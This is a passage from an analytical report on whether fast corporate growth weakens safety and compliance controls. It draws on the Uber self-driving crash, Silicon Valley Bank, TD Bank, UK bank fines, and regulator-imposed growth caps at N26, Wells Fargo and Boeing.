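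Two other safeguards might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had removed both. One was the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg moved. The braking system avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

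The other safeguard was a second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this allowed it to test more cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording easier. The NTSB agreed about the tablet but found that the remaining operator had more to do. She also had no colleague beside her who could notice that she was using her phone.

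Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two is the clearest link between expansion and a weaker safeguard in any of the four cases. Two operators who had shared a car could now run one each, so Uber could double its testing without hiring anyone. The NTSB dated the change to September and October 2017, so the control can be compared before and after. The comparison can't prove that a second operator would have seen Herzberg in time, but it seems very unlikely that the first would have watched television throughout the trip with a colleague in the next seat.

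Uber also did little to supervise the operators. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, about one for every 16. A camera recorded each operator's face, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. The operator in the crash had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a recording of her at work.

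Uber's written rules were stricter than its practice. Operators were supposed to be dismissed for using a phone while operating a car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Some of the retrained operators may have committed lesser breaches. But Uber also applied its drug-testing rules only sporadically, and didn't test the operator even after the crash. Together, these lapses suggest that Uber had grown more tolerant of rule-breaking.

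The technology probably encouraged drift too. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at noticing failures in an automated system when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Each uneventful trip would have made watching the road seem less necessary, much as successful launches reassured NASA's engineers.

Five days before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed an 890-word safety warning to the head of the self-driving unit and to other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information, a technology news site, made the warning public. Fortune (2018) quotes Miller's complaint that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" that February. According to Packt, which also relied on The Information,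 he had earlier asked colleagues to investigate a near-crash and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time".

The official crash figures look less alarming than Miller's email. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash, about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may also have been counting small scrapes and damage during manual driving. Even so, judging by their reported reply, his colleagues treated the frequency of incidents as a reason not to investigate them.

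The unit had no safety department for its managers to overrule. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The executives who received Miller's email had the power to stop the tests, as Uber showed by suspending them everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona could have intervened earlier but didn't require companies to apply for permission to test. Its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death.

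The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the collision. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. It didn't list growth as a cause. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

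When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had added controls that it could have had sooner. It had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created an independent safety department. However, Uber expected to take four to five years to complete a full safety management system, which it would need to identify new risks reliably.

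### Silicon Valley Bank's growth and its bonds

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology and life sciences start-ups and their investors. It failed in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The following month, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the bank's management and of its own supervision.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank's growth averaged about 55% a year. Investors were investing heavily in start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank.

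The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, mostly backed by mortgages and issued by the government or its agencies. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they would lose value if interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the bank held about $91 billion of securities that it intended to keep until they matured. Their average duration, a measure of their sensitivity to interest rates, was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would have cut their value by about 6%, or $5.6 billion. Accounting rules let the bank keep these bonds on its balance sheet at their original cost.

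The bank's customers also had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, because about 94% of their deposits were uninsured. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that growth in assets other than loans didn't generally predict poor results at banks. Silicon Valley Bank is an important exception, and it shows that banks still have to judge how changes in interest rates will affect their bonds.

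### Changed models and a vacant post

Silicon Valley Bank's board set limits on long-term interest rate risk that should have curbed its losses, but the bank had breached those limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. In April 2022, as rates were rising, managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay at the bank.

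As a simplified example, suppose a bank owns bonds with a duration of six years and assumes that its deposits behave like a two-year loan from its customers. The gap is four years, which is over the limit. If managers now assume a five-year loan instead, the gap falls to one year, even though the bonds and customers are the same. The Federal Reserve called Silicon Valley Bank's new assumptions "counterintuitive". Customers usually have more reason to move their money when rates rise, because they can earn more elsewhere.

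Managers at Silicon Valley Bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions. They didn't adequately highlight the problem to the board until November 2022. They also tried to arrange more emergency funding but hadn't finished by March 2023.

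Over five years of intermittent breaches without disaster, exceeding the limit became routine, which looks like a drift in norms. Changing the model was more deliberate. A staff shortage alone doesn't explain either, and the breaches began before the bank's fastest growth.

The people responsible for risk at Silicon Valley Bank were in a weak position to object. In a May 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's regulator told the board that the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature". Management's risk committees could only advise, while committees run by the business lines made most risk decisions. The board's own risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other executives present, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to assess that officer's performance. Senior managers' pay didn't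 depend on how well they managed risk.

Internal audit, the third line, left the risk function out of its plans for both 2020 and 2021, despite known weaknesses there. All three lines still had many unfilled posts, so the bank's controls lacked staff as well as authority.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the bank didn't fill the post until December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience to do the job at a large bank. The departure was therefore part of an attempt to strengthen risk management, though it is often presented as the moment when the bank lost its check on risk. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the function. Many had come from large banks but were so new that they were still assessing the basics in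 August.

Silicon Valley Bank's board risk committee more than doubled its meetings to 18, according to Banking Dive. But it still had to act on its concern, for example by selling bonds before rates rose further or by restoring the hedges.

Silicon Valley Bank's risk function may never have had much authority. In April 2020, supervisors described it as immature and lacking authority, tools and resources. They found much the same two years later, when the bank was far larger. The function had failed to gain authority as the bank grew, which is a different problem from losing authority it once had.

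### Supervisors who were also slow

Supervisors could have forced Silicon Valley Bank to act, but their oversight also lagged behind its growth. The hours they planned to spend on the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. They expanded the team from about eight people to 20 only in March 2021, after the bank moved into a category for larger institutions. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had raised the threshold for that category from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed tougher supervision by at least three years.

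The new supervisors soon found serious problems but hesitated to act. Their predecessors had rated the bank's management satisfactory in May 2021, and they were reluctant to reverse that rating within seven months without more evidence. The bank's strong profits and lack of losses also reassured them. They didn't lower the rating until August 2022. They also took more than seven months to prepare an agreement requiring the bank to fix its weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

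By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared the supervisors' work to management consulting and argued that they should have focused on the core financial risks. The record partly supports this. In three successive annual examinations, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding about it until November 2022.

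On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning.

The Federal Reserve concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that Federal Reserve supervisors had been too slow to recognise the problems and insist that the bank fix them. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, which makes its criticism of its supervisors somewhat more credible. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended guidance on weighing future risks as well as current financial results.

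### Which failures the inquiries link to growth

| Company | Growth | What the evidence documents | Basis for blaming growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | About 8% a year in vehicles sold | Failure to disclose known defects | The president's testimony |
| Facebook in Myanmar | About 20 million users by 2018 | Capacity shortfall from an early stage; outsiders' warnings ignored | A comparison of users with reviewers |
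| Uber's self-driving unit | New in 2015, over 1,000 staff by 2018 | Drift in norms; removal of safeguards; no safety department | Uber's wish to test more cars |
| Silicon Valley Bank | About 55% a year in assets | Weak authority; drift in norms; too few risk and audit staff | The Federal Reserve's findings |

Toyota is the clearest case in which growth is only the company's own explanation for what went wrong. A Silicon Valley Bank director gave supervisors a similar explanation in 2022, saying that controls always lag growth. In the bank's case, the Federal Reserve independently found that risk management hadn't kept pace. The director's claim makes the lag sound unavoidable, but the bank could have kept its hedges and its original model however fast it was growing.

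The Federal Reserve also warned that it is hard to tell from a single failure how much each cause contributed. Slower growth would have left Silicon Valley Bank with fewer bonds and more time to hire, but its managers would have had the same incentive to protect short-term profits. At Uber, slower expansion would have removed one reason to take the second operator out of the car, but it wouldn't have given the unit a safety department.

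## Whether growth causes the failures

People who blame fast growth for control failures usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Fast-growing companies have more control failures than comparable companies that grow slowly.
2. Growth causes at least some of the extra failures.
3. The fast-growing companies would have had fewer failures if they had grown more slowly.

Someone could accept the first premise and reject the others. Fast-growing companies might have more safety and control failures only because most of them are young. Growth might also cause some failures and prevent others by funding better systems, so a slower-growing company could have just as many.

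### Failures that come to light

The cases of Monzo, Coinbase and Uber can't show that fast-growing companies fail more often, because regulators and journalists rarely write about a company that tripled its customers and kept up with its checks. This is selection bias, the distortion that occurs when the way cases are selected is related to what the researcher wants to compare.

Whether a failure comes to light also depends partly on luck and on how hard the company looks for it. Barclays had banked a customer with suspicious income since 2015. According to the FCA, it began a significant investigation only in March 2021, after learning that the regulator was prosecuting another bank, NatWest, over the source of the same money. According to Coast FM's *Nationwide fined £44m for financial crime failures*, Nationwide, a British lender owned by its customers, said it had found its problems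 itself and reported them to the regulator. A company that looked less carefully might not have been fined.

The bank studies described earlier avoid much of this bias because they cover large banks whether or not anyone punished them. In 2022 the FCA also reviewed Britain's new online banks and found that, as a group, they needed to do more about financial crime. That is better evidence than a list of fines, but it doesn't show whether older banks would have done better in the same review. The first premise therefore has reasonable support for large banks growing at moderate speed, but very little direct support for companies in hypergrowth.

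### Slow-growing banks that failed

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other offences. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

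The US Department of Justice's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describe a "flat cost paradigm", TD's name for its executives' expectation that every department's budget would stay level from year to year. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%, or 8% a year. JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* summarises a US Treasury finding that TD knowingly spent about a tenth as much as similar banks.

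Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's monitoring software did not check 92% of transactions by number, worth $18.3 trillion. Staff repeatedly proposed ways to close the gap, without success. From 2014 to 2022 the bank added no new detection rules and removed at least nine. When it began monitoring Zelle, a payment service, it used two rules that flagged only customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. TD's customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules were almost useless.

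TD isn't a pure case of slow growth, since the US Department of Justice also refers to "rapid growth in the volume and risks" of its business. But growth can't account for TD's software checking as little as 8% of the work. In the hiring model above, a company with a six-month delay can check 96% of its work if the work grows by 8% a year, and 71% even if it doubles every year.

Nationwide also grew fairly slowly. Its share of British current accounts rose from about 7% in October 2016 to 10% in July 2021. If the national total stayed the same, its accounts grew by about 8% a year, compared with 77% a year for Monzo's customers. In December 2025 the FCA fined Nationwide £44.1 million for weaknesses during that period.

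Nationwide had classed only about 2,000 of its 18 million customers as high-risk. When it later improved its assessment, it found more than 18,000 others who might be high-risk. It had started building an automatic risk-rating system before October 2016, but the system wasn't fully working until early 2019. Its monitoring software produced alerts only once a month. One customer received £26 million in fraudulent furlough payments within eight days, and the tax authority spotted the fraud before Nationwide's staff.

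The FCA fined Barclays £39.3 million in July 2025 over one business customer, the gold trading company Stunt & Co. In just over a year the company received £46.8 million from a jeweller, Fowler Oldfield, in 561 payments, 361 of them for exactly £100,000. Barclays rated the company low-risk. In August 2016 law enforcement told the bank that Fowler Oldfield might be laundering money, but the team reviewing Stunt & Co's accounts never received that information. A court later convicted two Fowler Oldfield directors of money laundering and acquitted Stunt & Co's owner, on the basis that he hadn't known or suspected the money was criminal.

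The failure at Barclays looks more like a problem of size than of fast growth, because one part of a very large bank didn't know what another part had learned. At TD the problem was money, and at Nationwide it was slow delivery of repairs that managers knew were needed.

TD's control failures lasted almost ten years, Barclays' about six and Nationwide's about five, so all three banks had time to fix them. More time doesn't let controls catch up unless managers use it. But these cases don't show that slow growth is as risky as fast growth, because fast growth could still make such failures more likely.

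### Why fines can't settle the comparison

The FCA fined both Nationwide and Barclays more than it fined Monzo in the same year. It calculated the three fines in different ways, so the larger fines don't mean that Nationwide and Barclays had worse controls.

| | Monzo | Nationwide | Barclays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £111.8 million of revenue | £1,659 million of revenue | £46.8 million of suspect payments |
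| Percentage applied for seriousness | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Result | £16.8 million | £248.9 million, which the FCA cut to £57.2 million | £46.8 million |
| After other adjustments | £30.1 million | £63.0 million | £56.2 million |
| Fine after 30% settlement discount | £21.1 million | £44.1 million | £39.3 million |

The FCA put all three cases at the fourth of its five levels of seriousness. It then cut Nationwide's figure by more than three-quarters because it considered the amount disproportionate. Without that cut, the fine would have been about £192 million. Monzo's total includes the £10 million that the FCA added for deterrence. Nationwide's fine was larger in pounds, but Monzo's was larger as a share of the relevant revenue, at 19% compared with 2.7%. Neither comparison measures how well the banks' controls worked.

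A fair comparison must include companies that failed and companies that stayed sound, among both fast and slow growers.

| | Controls failed | Controls held | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fast growers | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 900 slow growers | 90 | 810 | 10% |

Most of the failures here occurred at slow-growing companies, even though a fast-growing company is twice as likely to have one. A list of fines covers only part of the "controls failed" column, so someone who had only that list might conclude that slow growth was more dangerous.

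To fill in the whole table, a researcher would have to list the companies before knowing how they turned out, and keep those that later closed or merged. The researcher would also need to measure the same kind of growth at every company and give each the same test, such as a batch of applications with forged documents.

Fines are also too rare to replace such a test. The FCA counted 13 fines for weak financial crime controls between 2021 and its announcement of Nationwide's penalty, and some banks received more than one of them. Barclays had already paid such fines in 2015 and 2022.

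Data on fraud could be more useful. According to an outside source that Monzo cited internally, by August 2020 the bank received a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of British current accounts. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for every bank that reported to that source, including banks that had not been fined. They would still need to allow for differences in customers, since fraudsters may prefer accounts they can open by phone.

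### Other differences between fast and slow growers

Even a complete table wouldn't show that growth caused the extra failures. Fast-growing companies are often young and small, and many face fierce competition, work in new markets with few regulations, or have founders who dislike rules. Any of these factors could weaken controls however fast the company grew. When such a factor also affects growth, it makes growth and failure appear more closely connected than they are, which is called confounding.

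Suppose 30% of young companies and 10% of old ones have a control failure, however fast they grow. If 80 of 100 fast growers are young, 26 of them will have a failure. If only 20 of 100 slow growers are young, 14 will. Fast growth will appear to almost double the risk even though it has no effect.

Researchers can account for age and size by comparing companies that are similar in both. A founder's attitude is much harder to measure. A founder who regards compliance officers as a nuisance may expand recklessly and also underpay the compliance team. Forcing such a company to grow more slowly would leave the same founder in charge, so its compliance team might stay weak.

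The economists Simi Kedia and Thomas Philippon provide evidence for two other confounders. In a 2005 version of *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, they found that large increases in reported fraud regularly followed periods of high share prices. A boom can give companies money to expand and managers a reason to exaggerate profits.

The 2006 version of Kedia and Philippon's *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting* examined how well shareholders could hold managers to account. Of 770 companies with data for 1995, 99 corrected their accounts between 1997 and 2002. Corrections were more likely at companies whose rules protected managers from shareholders, for example by letting shareholders replace only part of the board each year. Kedia and Philippon caution that honest managers may simply choose rules that give shareholders more power. Either way, a study that ignored how companies were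 governed could wrongly attribute these corrections to growth.

Frame and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing each bank with itself over time, but that doesn't separate the effect of growth from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. If a bank appoints an aggressive new chief executive who expands lending and sidelines the risk team, its growth and losses will rise together.

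Adjusting for too many differences between companies creates the opposite error, making growth look less harmful than it is. If fast growth weakens controls by filling a company with newcomers, comparing only companies with equal shares of newcomers leaves part of that harm out of the estimate. Researchers can usually adjust safely for a company's age, because growth can't change when it was founded. Adjusting for staff experience, workload or the compliance team's authority can hide some of the harm, because growth may affect all three.

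The second premise doesn't require growth to be the only cause of the failures. Growth probably contributed to Coinbase's backlog of alerts and to Uber's decision to put one operator in each car. These cases don't show how much of the general difference in failures between fast and slow growers is due to growth.

### Weak controls that produce growth

Weak controls can also cause fast growth, which is reverse causation. The FCA noted that Monzo's limited questions to new customers made it easier to open accounts. If a company signs up more customers because it checks them less, researchers will find fast growth and weak controls together even if growth does not weaken controls.

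Some of the extra customers may be criminals. A money launderer who had tried many financial institutions told investigators that TD's procedures were by far the most permissive, so he took most of his business there. According to the US Department of Justice, he and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank. That was a tiny fraction of TD's business, so criminals didn't drive the bank's overall growth. Most customers attracted by light checks are probably honest people who dislike filling in forms.

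False accounts can also lead a company to grow. In *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, Kedia and Philippon (2009) assume that investors can see how many people a company hires. A weak company pretending to be highly profitable would therefore have to hire like one that is.

In a simplified version of their model, each useful employee brings in $100,000 a year and costs $80,000. A strong company has useful work for 100 employees and makes a profit of $2 million. A weak company has useful work for only 60, so it would make $1.2 million if it hired only those 60. To pass as strong, it hires 100. It then brings in $6 million, pays $8 million in wages and loses $2 million. To report the same profit as the strong company, its managers have to invent $4 million, of which $3.2 million covers the wages of the 40 employees it didn't need.

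Kedia and Philippon tested this on American companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and mid-2002 because of accounting irregularities. They compared these companies with others of similar age and initial size in the same industry. While the accounts were wrong, the misreporting companies' staff grew 4.1 percentage points a year faster, and their buildings and equipment 4.4 points faster. Afterwards, both grew more slowly than at the comparison companies. The more a company had overstated its profits, the larger its extra hiring and subsequent reversal were.

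These results complicate the studies that link sales growth to weak financial controls. A company that invents sales will report faster growth because its controls are poor. Measuring growth by staff numbers instead of sales doesn't solve the problem, since the company may hire real people to make the invented sales believable.

However, reverse causation can't explain everything in Kedia and Philippon's data, because the companies were already growing quickly before they misreported. Kedia and Philippon think the companies probably misreported to keep looking like fast growers. If so, earlier growth did contribute to the failures, but by creating expectations that managers couldn't meet. More accountants might not have helped if the managers were determined to deceive them.

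Kedia and Philippon also compared the misreporting companies with honest ones whose market value had risen at a similar rate. Until the corrections, the two groups' hiring and investment showed no statistically significant difference. Because the researchers chose the honest companies for their similar growth, the comparison can't show whether fast growers misreport more often than slow ones.

The evidence has other limits. Outsiders such as regulators or independent auditors formally prompted only 16% of the corrections, and companies often didn't give the real reason. Some companies probably made mistakes rather than committing fraud. But chief executives exercised more of their share options during the misreported years than chief executives at comparable companies did, which is hard to explain if they believed the inflated figures.

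The remedy depends on whether growth weakens controls or weak controls produce growth. If growth overloads a control, slower growth gives staff time to recover. If a weak control produces the growth, slowing the company leaves the control weak, while repairing the control will also slow growth.

### Whether slower growth would have helped

The third premise has the weakest support, because nobody can compare the same company growing at two different speeds. It is most plausible where a surge in growth outpaced a control that took time to expand, as at Coinbase in 2021, and least plausible where managers had known about a cheap repair for years. The regulator warned Monzo about its missing customer information in 2017, before most of its growth, and Monzo might have ignored the warning even if it had grown more slowly.

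The number of failures can also be misleading. A company half the size will usually have fewer bad customers even if it catches the same share of them. And if one bank grows more slowly, some criminals will go to another, so the total harm may fall by less than that bank's figures suggest.

The best evidence would come from growth that changed for reasons unrelated to a company's controls, such as the surge in demand for Zoom's video calls at the start of the pandemic. Suppose one company has a surge like that, and the share of known bad cases it catches falls from 95% to 80%. At a similar company without a surge, the share falls from 95% to 92%. If the share would have fallen equally at both companies without the surge, then the surge caused 12 percentage points of the first company's 15-point drop.

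However, surges often come with other changes. The pandemic created new kinds of fraud, such as the false furlough claims that reached Nationwide, which would have tested a bank's controls even if it had gained no customers. Unexpected growth may also do more damage than planned growth, so a study of sudden surges could overstate the risk for a company that had prepared to double in size.

Limits on growth would be useful evidence too, but regulators usually impose them on companies whose controls are already poor, and tend to impose other remedies at the same time. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, barred TD's American banks from growing beyond the total assets they held on 30 September 2024. The same action included a $450 million penalty, an outside assessment and a wide programme of repairs (OCC, 2024). If TD's controls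 improve, it will be hard to tell how much the cap contributed.

A limit on growth that had nothing to do with the quality of a company's controls would give a clearer answer. For example, a regulator could randomly choose half of all newly licensed payments companies and cap them at 50,000 customers in their first year. Testers would send the same forged applications to every company at the end of that year, and again when each company reached 200,000 customers. The second test would compare companies of equal size that had grown at different speeds. If the capped companies caught more of the forgeries, that would be good evidence that slower growth had helped.

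## Which safeguards have held during rapid growth

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from safeguards that regulators and companies have already used. Controls can improve during fast growth, as they did at Robinhood, where reporting delays became shorter.

A safeguard should be more likely to survive rapid growth if it expands automatically with the business, as a software check on every payment does. It should also last longer if the people who profit from growth can't overrule it. These expectations are based on the safeguard's design, so it also matters whether anyone has seen it work while a company was growing.

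### The cap on N26's new customers

In October 2021 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, ordered the German online bank N26 to slow its growth. The order, described in BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), became binding on 6 November. It capped new customers at 50,000 a month and the bank's loans secured by property at €500 million. BaFin directly blamed the weaknesses in N26's risk management on its substantial growth, and a special commissioner monitored the repairs.

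N26 had been adding an average of 170,000 customers a month, according to Banking Dive, so the cap cut its intake by about 70%. The bank had around seven million customers at the time, which means it had been growing by roughly 30% a year before subtracting those who left. That is fast but well short of hypergrowth.

BaFin expected the cap to free resources for identity checks, transaction monitoring and reports of suspicious activity. Suppose a bank can properly check 100,000 applicants a month but receives 170,000, so 70,000 more people go unchecked each month. If a cap cuts new customers to 50,000 a month, the same staff can check all of them and also work through 50,000 old cases. A backlog of 500,000 would take ten months to clear. The cap doesn't reduce the work that existing customers create, such as monitoring their payments.

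BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Germany's financial regulator, Bafin, lifts growth limitations for N26*, and removed it on 1 June 2024. During the 31 months the limit was in place, N26 could add about 1.6 million customers, whereas at its earlier pace it would have added 5.3 million. Banking Dive reported that N26's revenue still grew by 27% in 2023, so a cap on customers doesn't necessarily stop a company from earning more. N26 (2024) said it had invested more than €100 million in compliance and related systems and staff over two years. That is over 20 times the €4.25 million fine it paid in 2021 for reporting suspicious activity late.

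The repairs were incomplete. A special audit in 2024, the year the cap ended, found serious deficiencies in how N26 managed risks, complaints and lending. In December 2025 BaFin imposed new restrictions and appointed another monitor, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). Banking Dive reported that N26 could no longer make mortgage loans in the Netherlands.

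N26 may have fixed the money laundering controls that BaFin was watching while other controls stayed weak. The new findings therefore don't prove that the cap failed, but they show that a bank can satisfy a regulator on one set of controls and still have serious problems with others. N26 now wants to grow from about six million revenue-generating customers to at least 12 million by 2030 (Hesse, 2026, *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden*). That would mean a net gain of about 125,000 customers a month, two and a half times the original cap.

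### Wells Fargo's seven years without growth

Wells Fargo's total assets had grown by only about 1% in 2017 when the Federal Reserve capped its size. But its managers had pushed hard for growth, partly through the sales targets behind the unauthorised accounts described earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) criticised the bank for prioritising overall growth without managing all its key risks.

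In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The order also required "separate and independent reporting lines", according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank’s growth* (2018). The bank agreed to replace four directors.

Wells Fargo executives expected to finish the work required to lift the Fed's asset cap by the end of 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). They thought the cap would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). The cap lasted more than seven years and, by one measure, cost the bank about $39 billion in profits. Levitt explains in *Wells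 Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that such estimates assume the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main competitors, so the true cost could be much lower or higher.

Levitt also explains why the repairs took so long. In one branch, a manager looking into a complaint found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bank had no adequate system to make sure staff processed such deposits quickly, and it had to check thousands of processes for similar gaps. Executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored it out of 100, and redo some of the work if the score was too low. The bank and the Federal Reserve spent months just agreeing on what "adopt and implement" a remedy meant.

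By 2024 Wells Fargo had added about 10,000 people to its risk and control groups and was spending about $2.5 billion a year more on them than in 2018, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Over roughly the same period, its total staff fell from 272,000 to 218,000. Control staff therefore became a much larger share of the workforce, which rarely happens at a company in hypergrowth.

The missed profits average about $5.3 billion a year, roughly twice the extra spending on controls. A cap this costly can make it cheaper to repair controls than to leave them broken, which a one-off fine often fails to do. But executives had that incentive for seven years, and the Federal Reserve rejected their plans several times. The repairs probably took so long mainly because it was difficult to find and fix so many weaknesses.

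The cap also hurt small businesses that had done nothing wrong. In 2020 the US government asked banks to arrange emergency loans for small businesses, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve agreed to an exception, but when the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million. At other times the cap hardly mattered. More than five years after it was imposed, the bank's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said weak demand for loans meant the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

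Some critics object to how much discretion a cap gives the regulator. David Zaring, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* that the Federal Reserve had been "problematically untransparent". He accepted that the bank's practices were deficient but argued that good risk management is a subjective standard for such a harsh penalty. A measurable condition, such as a minimum catch rate, would reduce this problem, though the bank might then neglect anything the condition didn't measure.

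The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap in June 2025, after an outside review and its own assessment of the bank. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review and once the bank had shown that its new risk programme was effective, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Most of the evidence for these decisions comes from years when the bank could not grow. Its assets rose by 11% in 2025, and in Wells Fargo's *2025 Annual Report* Scharf acknowledged that the bank still had to prove it could manage risk effectively while growing.

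### The limit on Boeing's output

Boeing wasn't growing fast either. Its deliveries of 737 jets fell from 580 in 2018 to 396 in 2023. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then limited Boeing to 38 MAX jets a month, a step it had never taken.

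For more than a year the limit had little direct effect, because investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept output well below it. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that Boeing reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). It kept its inspectors in the factories (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025).

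Boeing's production limit rose by about 11%, so the FAA could have stopped the next increase if quality had worsened. Boeing's chief executive was already predicting about 47 jets a month, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. Wells Fargo, by contrast, went from a fixed limit to none in one day. Raising a limit in steps looks better for a company with strong demand, because each step tests the controls under a little more pressure.

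| | N26 | Wells Fargo | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | $1.95 trillion in total assets | 38 737 MAX jets a month, later 42 |
| In force | November 2021 to May 2024 | February 2018 to June 2025 | From January 2024 |
| Growth beforehand | About 30% a year in customers | About 1% a year in assets | Fewer deliveries than in 2018 |
| Main cost | Up to 3.7 million fewer new customers | Perhaps $39 billion in missed profits | Little in 2024, when output was lower anyway |
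| Result | Better money laundering controls by N26's account, but new failings found in 2024 | The Federal Reserve judged the repairs effective | Inspectors approved a modest increase |

A growth cap doesn't expand with the business, but it limits how much the other controls have to expand. Its main strength is that executives can't lift it. Each of these caps also used a single number that was easy to check, unlike Monzo's restriction on high-risk customers, which the bank breached tens of thousands of times. A company can easily count 50,000 new accounts, but it needs the controls it lacks to tell which of them belong to high-risk customers.

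### Google's error budgets

Companies can also set their own rules for when to pause development. Google uses an error budget, which limits how often an online service may fail before engineers must stop changing it. Changes are a common cause of failures, so the rule ties the speed of development to how reliably the service runs.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* ties the release of new features to a service's recent reliability. Suppose a service has a target of being available 99.9% of the time. Over four weeks, the period the policy uses, that allows about 40 minutes of outages, called the error budget. Engineers can release features as fast as they like while outages stay within that budget. If the service fails for 25 minutes one week and 20 minutes the next, they halt all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

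The budget often has to cover small everyday errors as well as large outages. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through hypothetical cases in which these errors use half the budget of a service with a 99.9% target. That leaves less than 22 minutes a month for anything serious.

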